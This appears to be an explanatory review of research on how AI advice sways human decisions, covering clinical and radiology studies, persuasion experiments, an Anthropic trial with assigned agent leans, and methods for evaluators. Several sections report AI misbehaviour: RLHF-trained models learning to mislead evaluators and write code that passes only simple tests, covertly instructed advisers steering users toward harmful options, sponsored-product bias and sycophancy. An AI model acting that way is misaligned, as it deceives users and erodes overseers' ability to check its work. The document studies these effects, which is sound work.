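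Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the three unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the errors was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

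In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, whose mistakes were left in. Accuracy was 5 percentage points higher with a single diagnosis and little explanation than when working alone, and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but both differences could be due to chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

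When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a single diagnosis. Those who saw a list of diagnoses gave GPT-4's first choice between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong. The researchers suggest that the list may have discouraged radiologists from considering other possibilities. But GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the single diagnosis and seven with the list, so the three groups did not see the same errors. Some radiologists would also have made those mistakes without advice.

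The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues improved too, from 70.8% to 82.6%, with advice from Llama-4 Scout. They made 110 helpful changes and 23 harmful ones. By contrast, the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made 29 helpful changes and 38 harmful ones in 560 assessments. They were estimating whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common.

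A low rate of harmful changes across all decisions may simply mean that the AI seldom gave wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of 7% because it divides the 38 harmful changes by all 560 assessments, including those with correct advice. The same method would give a rate of only 3% for Chanda's physicians, but they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were initially right and the model was wrong.

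The evidence on experience is less consistent for language models. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who named skin diseases from photographs. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. The steady accuracy is weak evidence that the physicians resisted the AI, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without it and they had few correct answers to lose. The share who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better measure. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

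Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar benefits for radiologists with more than 12 years of experience and those with less. Requarth argues that expertise offers little protection, citing a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a detection aid. Together, the studies suggest that experience helps when doctors can check a suggestion against what they already know, but a hospital should not assume that its senior staff can't be misled.

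### One adviser arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues ran the quiz experiment to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders. They randomly assigned 888 people to take the quiz alone, with a human persuader or with Claude. Each question had two possible answers and came from one of three sets, called trivia, illusion and forecasting. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

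| Adviser | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 27.3 points |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 15.6 points |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Accuracy was 12 points higher when Claude argued for right answers and 15 points lower when it argued for wrong ones. If the experiment had tested only right answers, a reader might have credited the gain to the truth of Claude's arguments. Having the same adviser argue for both right and wrong answers on the same kinds of question keeps its style and skill constant while the truth of its position varies. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much the adviser moves people's answers, and it was about 1.7 times as large for Claude as for the paid humans.

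Claude influenced people strongly, but it argued for each side about equally often, so its effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. The average loss was about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effects on accuracy cancelled out completely.

The same figures give a rough estimate for an adviser that is right more often. If Claude argued for the right answer 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 12.2 − 0.1 × 15.1 = 9.5 points, compared with 6.2 for human persuaders who were right equally often. Claude would be the better adviser if both were right more than about 62% of the time. Below that rate, Claude's greater persuasiveness would make it the worse adviser.

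People who took the quiz alone got about 70% of the questions right, so a persuader had much less room to raise accuracy than to lower it. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers, which is 41% of the answers that would have been wrong. It lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, which is 22% of the answers that would have been right. Relative to the room available, Claude was therefore more effective when it argued for the truth. Quiz takers' own knowledge may have protected them, or Claude may have produced weaker arguments for false answers, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

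Catching Claude in an error made people more sceptical of it. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, overall acceptance of its answers fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, people who took the quiz alone scored 75.3%, compared with 83.6% for those the model steered towards the right answer and 57.8% for those it steered towards the wrong one.

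In both experiments, the models were told to persuade, as an adviser with a hidden aim might be. An ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake may argue less forcefully. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more than the human persuaders, and this difference statistically accounted for part of its advantage.

### Comparing susceptibility across studies

The studies report susceptibility in different ways, but some results can be converted to a common measure, the share of correct answers that people lost because of wrong advice. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% without advice to 55% with wrong advice, people have lost 15/70, or 21%, of their correct answers. The calculation requires a baseline of unaided accuracy, which the mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan lack.

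| Study and participants | Adviser | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants | Step 3.5 Flash | nearly all | 67% |
| Brain aneurysms, inexperienced readers | AI marking of scans | half | 63% |
| Brain aneurysms, very experienced readers | AI marking of scans | half | 0% |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | Llama-4 Scout with sources | about one in eight | 35% |
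| Xu and colleagues, general public | Image classifier with text by GPT-4V | one in six | about 30% |
| Liu and colleagues, quiz takers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | half | 22% |

Wrong advice made people less accurate in every row except the one for very experienced aneurysm readers. The size of the drop does not follow the error rate, probably because the tasks differ so much. A quiz taker can often reason about the answer, but most people cannot check the colour of a turtle in a film they barely remember. The figure for Xu and colleagues depends on the assumption that people were as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest.

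The studies' results differ most on explanations. Explanations written by GPT-4V made the public more likely to follow an AI's mistakes, while step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 helped radiologists without making them noticeably more likely to accept its wrong diagnoses. This may be because the radiologists could compare the reasoning with their own knowledge of the disease, but the two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of text.

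Most of these language models are well behind the current best ones, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose theirs because it failed. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. An evaluator testing a new model should therefore collect that model's own errors instead of reusing an older model's.

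## Measuring influence when no answer is agreed to be correct

Tests with wrong advice need questions that have right answers, and many important decisions don't have one. For example, a sensible hospital board could spend a donation on either a scanner or more nurses. Nobody can mark either choice as correct, so an evaluator can measure how much an AI influences the decision but not whether it makes the decision more accurate.

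Some questions have no answer yet but will have one later. If people forecast an election with an AI's help, for example, an evaluator can score the forecasts after the vote. Other questions depend on what someone wants or values, and no later evidence will settle them.

### Randomising the AI's lean

AI's *lean* is the option it favours on a question with more than one defensible answer. Randomising the lean, one of the designs described earlier, shows how much it matters. An evaluator flips a coin for each participant and compares the two groups:

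effect of the lean = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the AI each person talks to favours A or B. Of the 50 people whose AI favours A, 40 choose A, and of the 50 whose AI favours B, 15 choose A. The effect is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points. People who would choose A whichever option the AI favoured add equally to both shares, apart from chance, so the subtraction removes them. The option the AI favoured therefore determined the choice of at least half of the participants.

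An effect of 50 points means that the AI changed at least 25% of decisions, compared with what people would have decided without it. Someone who goes along with either lean would have chosen one of the two options anyway, and a fair coin flip makes the AI lean toward that option half of the time. In ordinary use, nobody flips a coin and the lean may be the same every time. Among people who go along with it, the AI would then change no decisions if they already preferred that option, and all of them if they preferred the other.

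The rate at which people agree with a randomised lean carries the same information as the effect:

agreement = 50% + half the effect of the lean

In the example, 80% of the first group and 70% of the second chose the favoured option, an average of 75%. Because of the coin, the expected agreement without the lean is 50%, so the other 25 percentage points come from the lean.

When there are more than two options, the evaluator measures how much more often people choose each option when the AI favours it than when the AI favours another, then averages the differences. Independent experts should first confirm that every option is defensible. If one has a hidden flaw, people will have a good reason to reject it whichever option the AI favours.

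The subtraction also removes any influence that is the same under both leans. An AI that always presents a decision as a choice between A and B may stop people from thinking of C, and this would not show up in the effect. Detecting it requires a comparison group that decides without the AI.

### Analysts working with an AI agent

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used randomised leans in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, which means using data to work out what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8) to analyse records from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity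 and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces Anthropic's description of the five decisions.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time ("difference-in-differences") |
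| Which farms the estimate should cover | The full membership | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

In Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), a coin flip determined the agent's lean for each participant and each decision, and hidden instructions gave the agent that lean. The instructions also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent's lean was assigned.

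The researchers needed to assign leans because the agent's own preferences hardly vary. When they ran it without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If most analysts had also chosen those options, nobody could have told whether they were following the agent or would have made the same choices alone.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026) reports rates of 92%, 82%, 81% and 90% for the four decisions in order. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four quantities to estimate.

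| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Policy recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The first row matches the 86%, since half of 72 is 36. By the earlier reasoning, the coin determined at least 72% of the analytical decisions, and the agent changed at least 36% of them from what the analysts would have decided without it.

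The effects on the recommendation could be due to chance. But each lean had only about 25 participants, so the trial could easily miss a real effect of 17 points. The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly. The leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The choice of measure or method could presumably move an estimate across that threshold.

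The 82% is a rough figure because it comes from an exploratory analysis with only about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of the four leans. Still, an evaluator who had randomised only the lean on the final recommendation would have found a modest, uncertain effect and missed most of the agent's influence. In a task with several steps, the evaluator should randomise the lean at each step.

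The last row of the table shows that participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. The 6% is an estimate of how often people would switch anyway, like the result from a control group that answers twice without advice. But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, so the comparison probably uses fewer than 50 of the roughly 200 analytical decisions.

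In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so many may have had no opinion when the agent spoke. Much of the agent's influence may therefore have come from giving them one. A before-and-after design would have missed this influence, or prevented it by asking for a first answer.

### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants explained their decisions without access to the agent. Most correctly recalled what they had chosen, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

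RedUSERS also reports that participants who felt the recommendation was their own were influenced as much as those who did not. Participants who always followed the assigned leans were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, and nobody suspected that the leans were assigned.

People who did not mention the agent may still have known about its role. Someone asked to justify a statistical method would normally give the reasons for it, not say who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. But a manager reading these explanations would have had little indication of how much the agent had shaped the work.

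People also misreport influences other than AI. Requarth's article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features or their professional judgement.

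Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the lean's effect in the Anthropic trial either. But the trial had 50 participants, which may be too few to detect a moderate benefit from experience.

### Strong influence alongside fewer errors

In the trial, the agent may also have improved the work while shaping it. Of 61 people recruited, 11 did the analysis without the agent. Serious errors in method or code appeared in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

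This comparison was not randomised. RedUSERS reports that the 11 chose not to use the agent, and that Anthropic acknowledges they are not directly comparable with the other 50. The percentages correspond to about six people out of 11 and three out of 50, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But people who turn down a coding agent may differ in programming skill or in how hard they planned to work, and either could explain the errors. To find out whether the agent reduced errors, the researchers would have had to assign people at random to work without it.

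Other evidence points the opposite way. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more to it finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's work. This comparison has the same weakness because participants chose how much to delegate. Less skilled people may have delegated more, and they would have made more mistakes anyway.

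An agent can prevent coding errors and also settle most of the judgement calls. Only the errors can be scored against a correct answer, so an evaluator should report the two separately. For example, a reader can't tell from a low error rate who chose the productivity measure.

The 72-point effect may not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic told the agent to argue for one side, and an agent without that instruction might press its preference less. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. Analysts who had studied farm productivity for a decade would probably have had more opinions of their own. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

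The participants can also be defended. If both options are reasonable, accepting the agent's choice saves time and breaks no rule of good analysis. This defense is strongest when the options lead to similar conclusions. Here, though, the choices appear to have determined whether the cooperative would keep its advisory service, so it had reason to want someone to weigh them. The options also measured different things. Yield per hectare matters most to a cooperative that is short of land, while yield per unit of cost matters most to one that is short of money.

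### Political persuasion and the accuracy of claims

Political opinions are the most heavily studied case of influence without a correct answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments covered 707 political issues and used 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained further to be persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group.

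The most persuasive set-up moved attitudes by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. About two fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

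The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with real or apparent facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that most were accurate, but that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For example, when they told GPT-4o to focus on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

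The number of claims could explain both the persuasiveness and the inaccuracy, because a model that has to produce many facts in a short conversation may run out of those it can state reliably. This result therefore does not show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A developer who measured only how far attitudes moved would still have preferred the version that misinformed people most. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by also checking the accuracy of the AI's claims, which is possible even when the question itself has no right answer.

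The experiments measured attitudes instead of decisions. Someone who moves from 70 to 86 on the scale still agrees with the statement and may vote the same way.

### A conversation that left average donations unchanged

The donation experiment reported by Cheung shows the opposite problem, because people rated AI advice highly but did not give more or less. Some of the 572 participants advised others. Those making a decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some of them first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant.

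| Adviser | Average donation | Advisers who suggested an amount | Average amount suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | 64% | £36.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | 33% | £35.90 |
| None | £30.40 | – | – |

The differences between the average donations could be due to chance, but the experiment does not rule out a modest effect. Compared with no advice, the chatbot could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. The groups also followed different steps, because only people with an adviser stated a preference before making their final decision.

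The chatbot might have had little influence, or it might have pushed different people in different directions. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with people, it suggested giving far less, and it affirmed what they were already inclined to do in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model's lean when an evaluator questions it directly may therefore differ from its lean in conversations with users.

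Randomising the suggestion would separate the two explanations. Suppose an evaluator had the chatbot recommend £20 to half of the participants and £60 to the rest, with equally good arguments. If the £60 group gave £10 more on average, donations would have moved by a quarter of the £40 difference between the suggestions. If the averages did not differ, the evaluator could be more confident that the chatbot had little influence on this decision.

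Participants who thought their adviser was more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with them and reassure them, also tended to rate the adviser as less manipulative. The correlation was about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers. Asking people whether an AI manipulated them may therefore mostly measure whether it agreed with them.

### Sound reasoning and accurate claims as substitutes

Without a correct answer, an evaluator can still assess whether an AI improved a decision in other ways, and the reasoning is the easiest to check. An analysis can contain a coding error or a misread table whichever option the analyst chose. It can also be inconsistent, as when someone estimates that a service falls short of the board's threshold but recommends extending it anyway. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested for this inconsistency by checking whether the agent's lean led people to contradict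 their own estimates.

Reviewers should rate work done with and without the AI, without knowing which option it favoured. They should not consult the same model, because its bias may affect their ratings. Even independent experts are an imperfect standard. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) challenges the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas are fixed. Asking reviewers to rate some pieces twice, weeks apart, shows how much their judgement varies. If a reviewer's two ratings of the same analysis differ by ten points, a three-point advantage for work done with the AI is weak evidence that the AI improved the work.

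Checking whether claims are true is more objective, but it doesn't detect one-sided advice. The agent in the Anthropic trial was supposed to make the best honest case for its side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Even if every claim it made was true, the analysts would have heard mostly one side of the argument.

An evaluator can test whether an AI gives people a lopsided understanding by listing the main considerations for each option before the experiment and counting how many the AI mentions. The evaluator can then ask participants to name the considerations they know. Suppose they recall four of the five points for the option their AI favoured and one of the five for the other. If the AI was randomly assigned which option to favour, the gap of three points measures how lopsided it has made their understanding, although each person may be able to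 defend their choice well.

### Stated values and later endorsement as substitutes

A decision can also be good because it suits the person who makes it. The evaluator asks people what matters to them, has someone work out which option fits best, and checks whether the AI makes people more likely to choose that option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes between advice that matches the decision a person's values favour and advice that matches the reasons for it. The researchers built three advisers from each participant's values. One matched both the decision and the reasons, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants met all three across eight everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask.

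The separation is useful because an AI can appeal to someone's values and still recommend an option that serves those values badly. For example, an adviser might tell a person who cares about family to take a better-paid job abroad for the family's sake. This advice would pass a check that looked only at the reasons given.

An AI can influence a person's values as well as their decision. If an AI argues that a cooperative should care most about its use of land, the analyst may later say that land use mattered most. The choice will then fit the analyst's stated values because the AI shaped both. The evaluator should record values before any contact with the AI. It is also worth asking again afterwards, because people may learn something from the conversation that gives them good reason to revise their priorities.

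Randomising which option the AI favours shows how far people's later answers about their values can be trusted. Suppose 65% of people say that cost matters more than land use after the AI has favoured the cost measure, compared with 40% after it has favoured the land measure. The AI's lean has changed the share by 25 percentage points, so checking whether a decision fits people's stated values is no longer an independent test of that decision.

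The remaining substitute is endorsement, which means asking whether people stand by a decision after they have had time to think. A weak version is to ask immediately whether the AI helped. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Each scenario set out constraints that made one of four options the best. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option.

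Those advisers moved preferences towards the inferior options by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called a neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for an adviser with a hidden goal and 79% for one that also used known influence tactics. An evaluator who saw only the 87% would probably still have approved the adviser. The decisions were hypothetical, and some participants volunteered that they had noticed a possible ulterior motive.

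A better test of endorsement would give people time, present the best case for each option and tell them that the AI had an assigned lean. Even then, a high rate of endorsement can mislead. Suppose 50 people have an AI that favours A, 50 have one that favours B, and 43 people in each group choose the option their AI favours. Then 86% of the first group and 14% of the second choose A, so the lean has an effect of 72 percentage points. A week later, after reading both cases, three of those 43 people in each group switch to the other option and nobody else changes. This means 94 of the 100 participants have endorsed their original decision. But 80% of the first group and 20% of the second now choose A, so the lean still has an effect of 60 points.

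If reflection had removed the AI's influence, the two groups would choose A equally often. The evaluator should therefore report how much the AI's lean still affects choices after reflection, as well as the rate of endorsement. A lasting effect does not show that people were harmed, because someone who finds two options equally good has no reason to switch.

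## When strong influence with little improvement suggests misalignment

An evaluator who finds that an AI changes many decisions without improving them has learned something about its effects. Whether the finding is also evidence about the AI's aims takes a further argument. An AI is *misaligned* with its users when it works towards something other than what they want from it, whether because of its training, its instructions or a goal of its own. The case for suspecting this has four steps:

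1. An adviser that serves its user tries to change a decision only when the change is likely to help.
2. If the adviser is competent, most of the changes it causes should be helpful, so their orientation should be well above zero.
3. If it changes many decisions and orientation is near zero, people may be responding to something other than the merit of the advice, such as its fluency or the effort of disagreeing.
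4. Training or instructions that reward an AI for moving people, whether or not this helps them, would produce this pattern.

The argument supports misalignment as a possible cause but doesn't rule out others. It depends heavily on the assumption that the AI is competent, because an honest adviser that knows no more than its users will also change decisions without improving them.

### Training that rewards being convincing

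Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. People can only reward what looks right to them, so a convincing wrong answer may score as well as a correct one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question, or ten minutes to judge a program. For the questions, the researchers tried two sources of training feedback, ratings from the same task and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares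 responses from different models.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

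Evaluators approved more of the trained models' outputs, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first kind of training, evaluators picked the right one of two answers only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

For programs, the researchers first observed that people checking code typically write two or three simple tests. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more demanding ones. On the questions, the trained model invented evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less.

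When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that rewarding approval caused the problem. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the time limits were tight. Nobody judged the questions without a model's answer, so the experiment shows how training changed the models' influence but not how much either version influenced people compared with no AI.

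More recent research has focused on sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how it could arise. If raters favour answers that match what the user already believes, the model that predicts their ratings can learn to score agreement highly for its own sake. Training an AI to maximise those predicted ratings then makes it more sycophantic.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for this bias in three collections of human comparisons. Raters often preferred the more validating response in two of them, but often marked it down in the third. Much of the validation they preferred was deserved, because the user had said something true. Responses that agreed inappropriately were only slightly more likely to win in the first two collections, and about as likely to lose as to win in the third. These findings weaken the simple claim that people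 teach models to flatter them. A model could still learn to agree too readily from users who are mostly right, since agreement and reward are correlated in their data.

A minority of biased users may also be enough to make an assistant more dishonest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in simulations where only 10% of the users the assistant learned from were biased.

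Flattery is common in AI models. Myra Cheng and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that models affirmed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than humans did. According to Particle.news' *Studies Warn Chatbots Over‑Affirm Users as Broader AI Risks Intensify*, participants rated the flattering replies as better and became more certain that they were right. The researchers point out that companies have little incentive to remove flattery, because users like it.

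Flattery and persuasiveness affect decisions differently, though. An AI that tells people what they already think will change few decisions, so its harm appears as higher confidence and uncorrected wrong first answers. In Cheung's donation experiment, chatbots that people rated as sycophantic did not change average donations. An AI that changes many decisions with little improvement is more like the persuasive models of Wen and colleagues than like a flatterer.

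*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a hypothetical AI that values both accuracy and how well off its users feel, and therefore tilts its advice towards what they would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for its predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser because the advice depends less on the facts.

### An aim the user does not share

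An adviser may also work for someone other than the person it advises. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in the 233-person experiment described earlier, using three advisers all running on GPT-4o. They reported it in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which the journal PNAS published in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

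Each participant read three scenarios, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a quarrel with a friend). They rated four options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The first adviser was neutral and had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden aim of scoring points: 100 if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of known influence tactics.

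| Decision and adviser | Switched to the best option | Switched to a harmful option | All switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 31.7% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 5.3% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 4.4% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Emotional, neutral | 28.2% | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 11.7% | 42.3% | 54.0% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 13.0% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

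In the financial scenarios, people switched their choices about as often after advice from each of the three advisers. An evaluator who measured only influence would have had trouble telling the neutral adviser from the other two. The difference was mainly in which options people ended up with. The manipulative tactics added little, so an adviser whose aim conflicts with the user's can do harm without any special skill in manipulation.

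According to Nonalgorithmic, the published version reports that the odds of preferring a worse option rose by a factor of roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) describes this as people choosing such options five to eight times "more often", which would be a much larger effect. For example, a rise from 45% to 83% multiplies the odds by about six but less than doubles the frequency.

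Most people still called the steering advisers helpful in both the financial and the emotional scenarios (76% to 86% in the emotional ones). In the financial scenarios, 13% of people mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked when their adviser had only the hidden aim, and 29% did when it also used tactics. Fewer than 10% noticed in the emotional scenarios.

These advisers followed their instructions, so they were misaligned with the user but not with whoever wrote the instructions. The experiment shows that people follow such advisers, but not that products in use have such aims. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, come closer to commercial practice by testing how models handle a conflict between the user's interests and a company's. Most models put the company first in many of the situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product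 that cost almost twice as much.

Wu and colleagues tested only what models recommend, while the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues measured what people chose. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 64% of people chose the better fund on their own, 87% chose it when a chatbot promoted it, and 34% chose it when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concludes that disclosure is not enough and that providers should have to monitor and audit the objectives built into their systems.

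### Reviewers who adopt the AI's view

Many organisations rely on a person to check an AI's work, but the check is only useful if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer working independently catches 70% of its mistakes. Then 3% of cases end in an error. If the reviewer instead adopts the AI's view in half of all cases, they catch only 35% of the mistakes, and 6.5% of cases end in an error, even though a person still signs every decision.

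In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians on cases from neurocritical care, a field they all knew. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one that steered them towards correct options and one that steered them towards harmful ones. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the first set and 49% of the time with the second, while correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the instructions that steered towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

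The comparison shows that a specialist with full authority to overrule an AI may not do so. The Anthropic trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues found something similar in analysts, who repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their own choices. Because the physician comparison was between good and bad steering, it doesn't show what the physicians would have done alone.

Tamkin, one of that trial's researchers, argues in the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* that people could lose track of what AI agents are doing even if no agent is misaligned. Tamkin proposes measuring when people hand over control and how easily they can take it back. Strong influence on reviewers is therefore a warning about oversight, whatever the AI's aims. An accurate AI may do no harm for years, but if an update changes it, nobody will be able to notice.

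Reviewers who aren't independent of the AI can also hide a pattern of strong influence with little improvement. If their verdicts serve as the ground truth and they have already seen the AI's answer, some of its mistakes will count as correct and its accuracy gain will look larger than it is.

### Innocent explanations

The most common innocent explanation is probably that the AI is no more accurate than its users. Suppose both are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 42% of the questions (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and the AI will be right in half of those cases. If users always adopt the AI's answer, it will change 42% of their decisions and leave their accuracy at 70%, even if it is completely honest.

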